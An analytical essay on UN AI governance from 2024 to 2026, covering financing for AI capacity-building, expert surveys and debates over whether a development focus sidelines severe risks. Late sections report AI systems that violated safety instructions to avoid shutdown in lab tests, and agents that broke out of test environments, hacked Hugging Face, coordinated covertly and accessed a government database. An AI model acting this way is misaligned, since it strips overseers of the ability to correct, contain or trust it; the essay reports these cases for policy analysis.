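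The Advisory Body conceded much of the point. Its members wrote that AI is "no panacea" for development and could make some problems worse, including climate change. They also warned that tools built by AI specialists who don't know the field often fail in practice even when they work on a computer. They added that AI in poorer countries depends on reliable electricity and internet access, which are themselves among the Goals.

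How far the objection holds depends on what is blocking a target. Sometimes the obstacle is a lack of information. SDGCounting and Kickert report that Benin's register of people eligible for social support covers every municipality but includes only about a third of the poor, and AI might well find many of the others. AI is a poor solution where the obstacle is debt, war or a government that does not want to spend money on the people concerned. The Compact does not make this distinction, and a finance minister would find a list of targets sorted by obstacle more useful than the list of 134.

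### Who has paid?

The experts proposed a global fund to address the AI divide. It would pay for shared computing power, data sets on subjects that companies have no commercial reason to cover, and help for local developers to adapt existing models, for example to train farmers in their own language. The experts did not intend it to pay for every country to develop frontier models. They knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run.

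Little of the existing money reaches organisations in poorer countries. The Advisory Body cites an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey of grants from mostly American foundations between 2018 and 2023. Only 10 per cent of the grants for AI projects on the Goals went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. Among private investments in companies working on the Goals, the share was 25 per cent, but nearly all of that went to China and only 3 per cent to other developing countries. These figures record where an organisation has its headquarters, so they show who controls the money but leave out spending in poorer countries by organisations based elsewhere, such as an American charity working in Kenya.

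In July 2025, Guterres answered the Compact's request for financing options with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He proposed a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years helping a group of countries acquire basic skills, computing power, data and a national strategy. If all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable shared that money equally, each would get $11 million to $33 million, less than half the cost of that training run.

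Guterres's ideas for raising the money rely on generosity. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. As a precedent, he pointed to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, and passengers have to pay the charge, whereas the platforms' donations would be voluntary. Another option, bonds modelled on those that finance vaccines, needs donor governments to make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years.

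The paper lists no pledges to the fund. Guterres listed much larger sums announced elsewhere, including a $60 billion fund for Africa and €200 billion of investment in the European Union, but he noted that in several cases nobody had clearly identified where the money would come from. Officials have marked the first milestone on financing, which was to submit the paper, as completed on *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations online tracker of the Compact's commitments.

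In February 2026, Guterres was still asking for money for a fund. He told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). It is unclear whether any donor has committed money since. Just before the Global Dialogue met in July, Guterres said he would soon present proposals to help countries build their capacity, the Namibian news site nbcnews.na reported.

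Global Partners Digital wanted the UN to monitor risks and coordinate human rights standards before any fund started distributing technology. The Scientific Panel was at work while the fund was still a target, so governments have partly followed that order, though more likely for lack of money than on principle.

Other parts of the plan have moved faster because they cost less. On 5 July 2026, centres from 19 countries and organisations launched in Geneva a UN-backed network for AI capacity-building, according to Fudan University's Chinese-language announcement, *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Institutions from China, Senegal and India led the preparations. Members plan to share courses, computing power and data, but the network has no fund to buy what they lack.

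The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026. The bank projects that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy if its use spreads widely. In October, staff from the two institutions met in Abidjan to move the scheme "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026).

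## Does putting development first push AI safety aside?

While UN officials looked for money to spread AI, companies in two countries were building almost all of the most capable systems. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The case against the UN's approach starts from this concentration. If severe risks come from a handful of laboratories and change within months, a forum of 193 governments that meets two days a year to discuss AI for the Goals will spend its time on the wrong subject. Worse, governments can then say they are already dealing with AI.

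This charge combines three claims, that the 2024 texts leave out severe risks, that these risks then lose attention and money to other priorities, and that a universal forum could not act on them anyway. The claims call for different remedies because governments can fill gaps in a text by rewriting it, but better wording will not make a forum able to act.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* on 29 August, a few weeks before the UN texts came out. The paper came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford. Under their proposal, summarised in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* on the OECD's AI website, the UN would bring governments together and build consensus at its own slow pace. Another organisation would assess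 the extreme risks of powerful AI on shorter timelines and pass its findings to the UN.

Their worry was about speed, and it would apply equally to a UN panel that studied only loss of control. It therefore supports the claim about universal forums much more than the claim that the focus on development is the problem.

### What the experts decided about severe risks

The charge of omission is correct for the Compact, whose paragraphs on AI do not mention loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. It is only partly correct for "Governing AI for Humanity". The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had talked to people who feared human extinction, and it stated that it had chosen to focus on "near-term opportunities and risks, based on science".

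The Secretary-General had also asked the experts to consider a new international agency for AI. They did not recommend one. Their reason relating to AI itself was that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Their other reason was practical, since governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation and the experts wanted proposals that could work within a year.

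The experts did say that such an agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, check that states keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. It could also promote peaceful uses of AI, so even an agency focused on safety would have had some development work.

The experts then suggested thresholds for starting a formal process towards an agency:

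- the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed"
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the systems of 2024

They had warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, so they proposed a "watching brief", in which the scientific panel would commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. Governments later dropped the digests, so the Panel can take up the thresholds in a thematic brief but does not have to.

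### Who worries about loss of control?

A survey that UN staff ran for the experts from 13 to 25 May 2024 gave some support to the near-term focus. The staff asked 348 AI specialists from 68 countries how worried they were that 14 kinds of harm would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. Answers ranged from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), and the table gives the average scores for some of the harms. The Western group is the UN's regional group for western Europe and several other countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia.

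| Harm | Western group | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as criminals | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Wrong information from AI in critical fields, such as medicine | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Harms to workers | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 |

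Unintended autonomous action came last among Western respondents and second to last among the others. Malicious use ranked near the top, but the question covered ordinary crime as well as terrorism, so the score is weak evidence of how much respondents worried about weapons of mass destruction.

In the survey, respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about loss of control than Western respondents were, by about a third of a point, although people often describe it as a preoccupation of rich countries. They were also more worried about most of the other harms, but the average gap across all 14 was only 0.13 points. The gap on autonomous action was the second largest, just behind the one on wrong information in critical fields.

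This calls for some caution because the UN drew its invitations largely from its own networks, and 38 of the 173 respondents from outside the Western group lived in a Western-group country. The result still makes it hard to argue that the UN must neglect loss of control to represent the global South.

The survey's 18-month horizon matters more than the ranking. It ended in November 2025, so a specialist who expected AI systems to slip out of control in 2027 could honestly have answered "not concerned". Governments therefore cannot use the survey to judge how much to worry about slower or later dangers. That would have required a second question with a longer horizon.

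### Could development help with safety?

Defenders of the UN's approach have three replies, and they work better for some risks than for others.

The experts argued that rules must "span the globe" to prevent arms races and a race to the bottom on safety. This argument is persuasive for misuse, because people could misuse a model from a single country outside the rules. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can run it on their own machines and train away its safeguards. The Panel found that the developer then has almost no way to stop them.

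The argument is weaker for loss of control during training. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. An agreement between the two would cover most places where a dangerous model could come from. Other countries' consent would matter mainly if developers moved there to escape the agreement.

Poorer countries are also harmed by AI, and the Panel found them more exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Teaching regulators to test for these problems is both capacity-building and safety work, but it doesn't let them inspect models that American companies keep inside their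 laboratories.

The most ambitious reply is that states could accept restraint on AI in return for a share of its benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is based on a similar exchange. States accept safeguards, including inspections, to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, the agency helps them use nuclear technology for energy, farming and medicine. According to the UN experts, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements.

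The experts acknowledged that the nuclear analogy has limits. Nuclear work depends on specific materials, which states largely control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. They expected AI weapons to be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

The 2024 texts did not ask countries for any restraint in return for help. A country could draw on the experts' proposed fund without promising to limit what it builds or to let anyone inspect it, and governments attached no safety conditions to the help they promised in the Compact. The closest the experts came was to suggest that the fund might pay for tools for security and safety testing. They also wrote that a future mechanism to enforce red lines might include shared benefits "as part of the bargain".

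The atomic bargain would in any case be awkward to copy. Many countries that accepted safeguards gave up nuclear weapons they might otherwise have built. Few countries that would need an AI fund could train a frontier model, so they would give up little by promising not to, and the promise would protect nobody. The restraint would have to come from the United States and China, which do not need the fund. Poorer countries could make smaller but useful commitments, such as allowing inspections of foreign-owned data centres on their territory and reporting incidents promptly.

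### Where the attention went in 2026

In July 2026, the Panel's 40 members wrote about severe risks much more directly than governments had in the Compact. They warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They reported that, in laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They also wrote that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed for an attack with chemical or biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains unclear.

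The Panel's report still covers development. Of the eight headings in its main evidence, three concern unequal access to AI and the conditions for using it well, and two mostly concern the difficulty of testing and controlling advanced systems.

The Panel then chose loss of control for its first thematic brief, announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

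The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair and a leading AI scientist, said researchers had long warned of three conditions: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

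This drew the opposite complaint from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026). In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argued that the Panel had elevated abstract risks of losing control and sidelined corporate liability. They saw the breach as a company's failure of oversight, and argued that treating it as a technical mystery leads to technical fixes. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body.

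They have a point about liability, because a company chose how to run the test and what to connect it to. But the Panel's announcement does say that the immediate lesson is the neglect of basic cybersecurity. Better cybersecurity and stricter liability could have prevented this breach, but they wouldn't explain why the agents pursued goals that nobody had given them, and a more capable agent may get past security that would have stopped these agents. The two diagnoses are compatible, so both groups may be right about the main facts.

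The Global Dialogue, whose mandate is tied much more closely to the Goals, had a different emphasis. After the July session in Geneva, its co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia wrote an 18-page summary. Protecting children from AI stood out among the summary's recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Child protection is a safety subject, though not one of the severe risks, and few governments would want to be seen disagreeing about it.

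The mandates may explain the difference, but scientists and diplomats would probably have chosen different subjects under any mandate, and the Panel wrote its brief after a dramatic incident. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that development language crowds out severe risks in the Dialogue, and better evidence that a body that controls its own agenda can avoid the problem.

At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes. The count includes even a single-sentence mention, so it doesn't measure how seriously governments take any particular risk. Days earlier, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

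Development did not crowd out attention to severe risks in 2026, and there was little money to divert from them because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue had a new budget. Attention to these risks may also depend on events, so it could be harder to sustain in a year without a serious breach.

### What could the Security Council do?

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council has 15 members and can adopt binding decisions, unlike the Dialogue. France called the meeting and argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make the issue a matter for the Council.

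The speakers from outside government made fairly specific requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for frontier AI to be licensed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

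Both executives run companies that would have to follow any such rules, and common standards could suit large firms better than small ones. Still, a scientist as well as an industry leader asked for incident reporting. Governments had left even voluntary reporting out of the Dialogue's mandate.

The major powers disagreed about who should act. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide how. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for development and security to be given equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for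 shared global governance.

The United States and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so binding international rules were not possible that September. This supports the claim that the UN cannot act on severe risks, but not the claim that the development framing is to blame. Kratsios objected to any global governance of AI, and a UN text that began with the risk of losing control of AI would hardly have changed his mind.

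Development language may have helped AI safety. The bloc of developing countries, which put capacity-building first, has enough members to block a resolution in the Assembly. A proposal for a panel only on loss of control might have failed, and then there would have been no UN brief on the Hugging Face breach. No one can check this, since governments never negotiated such a proposal.

Some of the work has moved elsewhere, much as Pouget and colleagues had recommended. The governments at the Bletchley summit had already commissioned a separate series of scientific reports on AI risk. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so findings are easy to pass along,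 but the two are less independent of each other than they look. The United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

A bilateral deal can be fast, but it leaves out other countries that AI incidents affect. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Even a wealthy country with allies, such as Australia, would still need someone to tell it about the next incident.

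### Have the experts' thresholds been reached?

The experts' first threshold was the *prospect* of systems that nobody can control or contain, which is easier to meet than the existence of such systems. In September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that stopping the Hugging Face breach gave no assurance that people can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. The panel left open whether current safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

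The heads of two companies that build such systems also raised the danger at the Security Council, Xinhua reports. Amodei said one of two major risks is that developers could lose control of AI systems if capabilities grow faster than their ability to control them. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them.

The threshold on uncontainable systems is probably met, because it requires only the prospect of such systems, and the Panel and the head of a leading developer now treat loss of control as a serious possibility. The July agents themselves were not uncontainable, since people stopped them. The Hugging Face breach does not meet the threshold on untraceable systems, because investigators knew whose agents they were. Superintelligence is harder to judge, because the experts did not define it and AI has improved greatly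 since they wrote.

The experts offered their list of thresholds as possible reasons to begin a formal process and left the decision to member states, so reaching a threshold triggers nothing by itself. No UN body is responsible for declaring that a threshold has been met. Governments could take up the question at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where the co-chairs are supposed to look for agreement on priorities.
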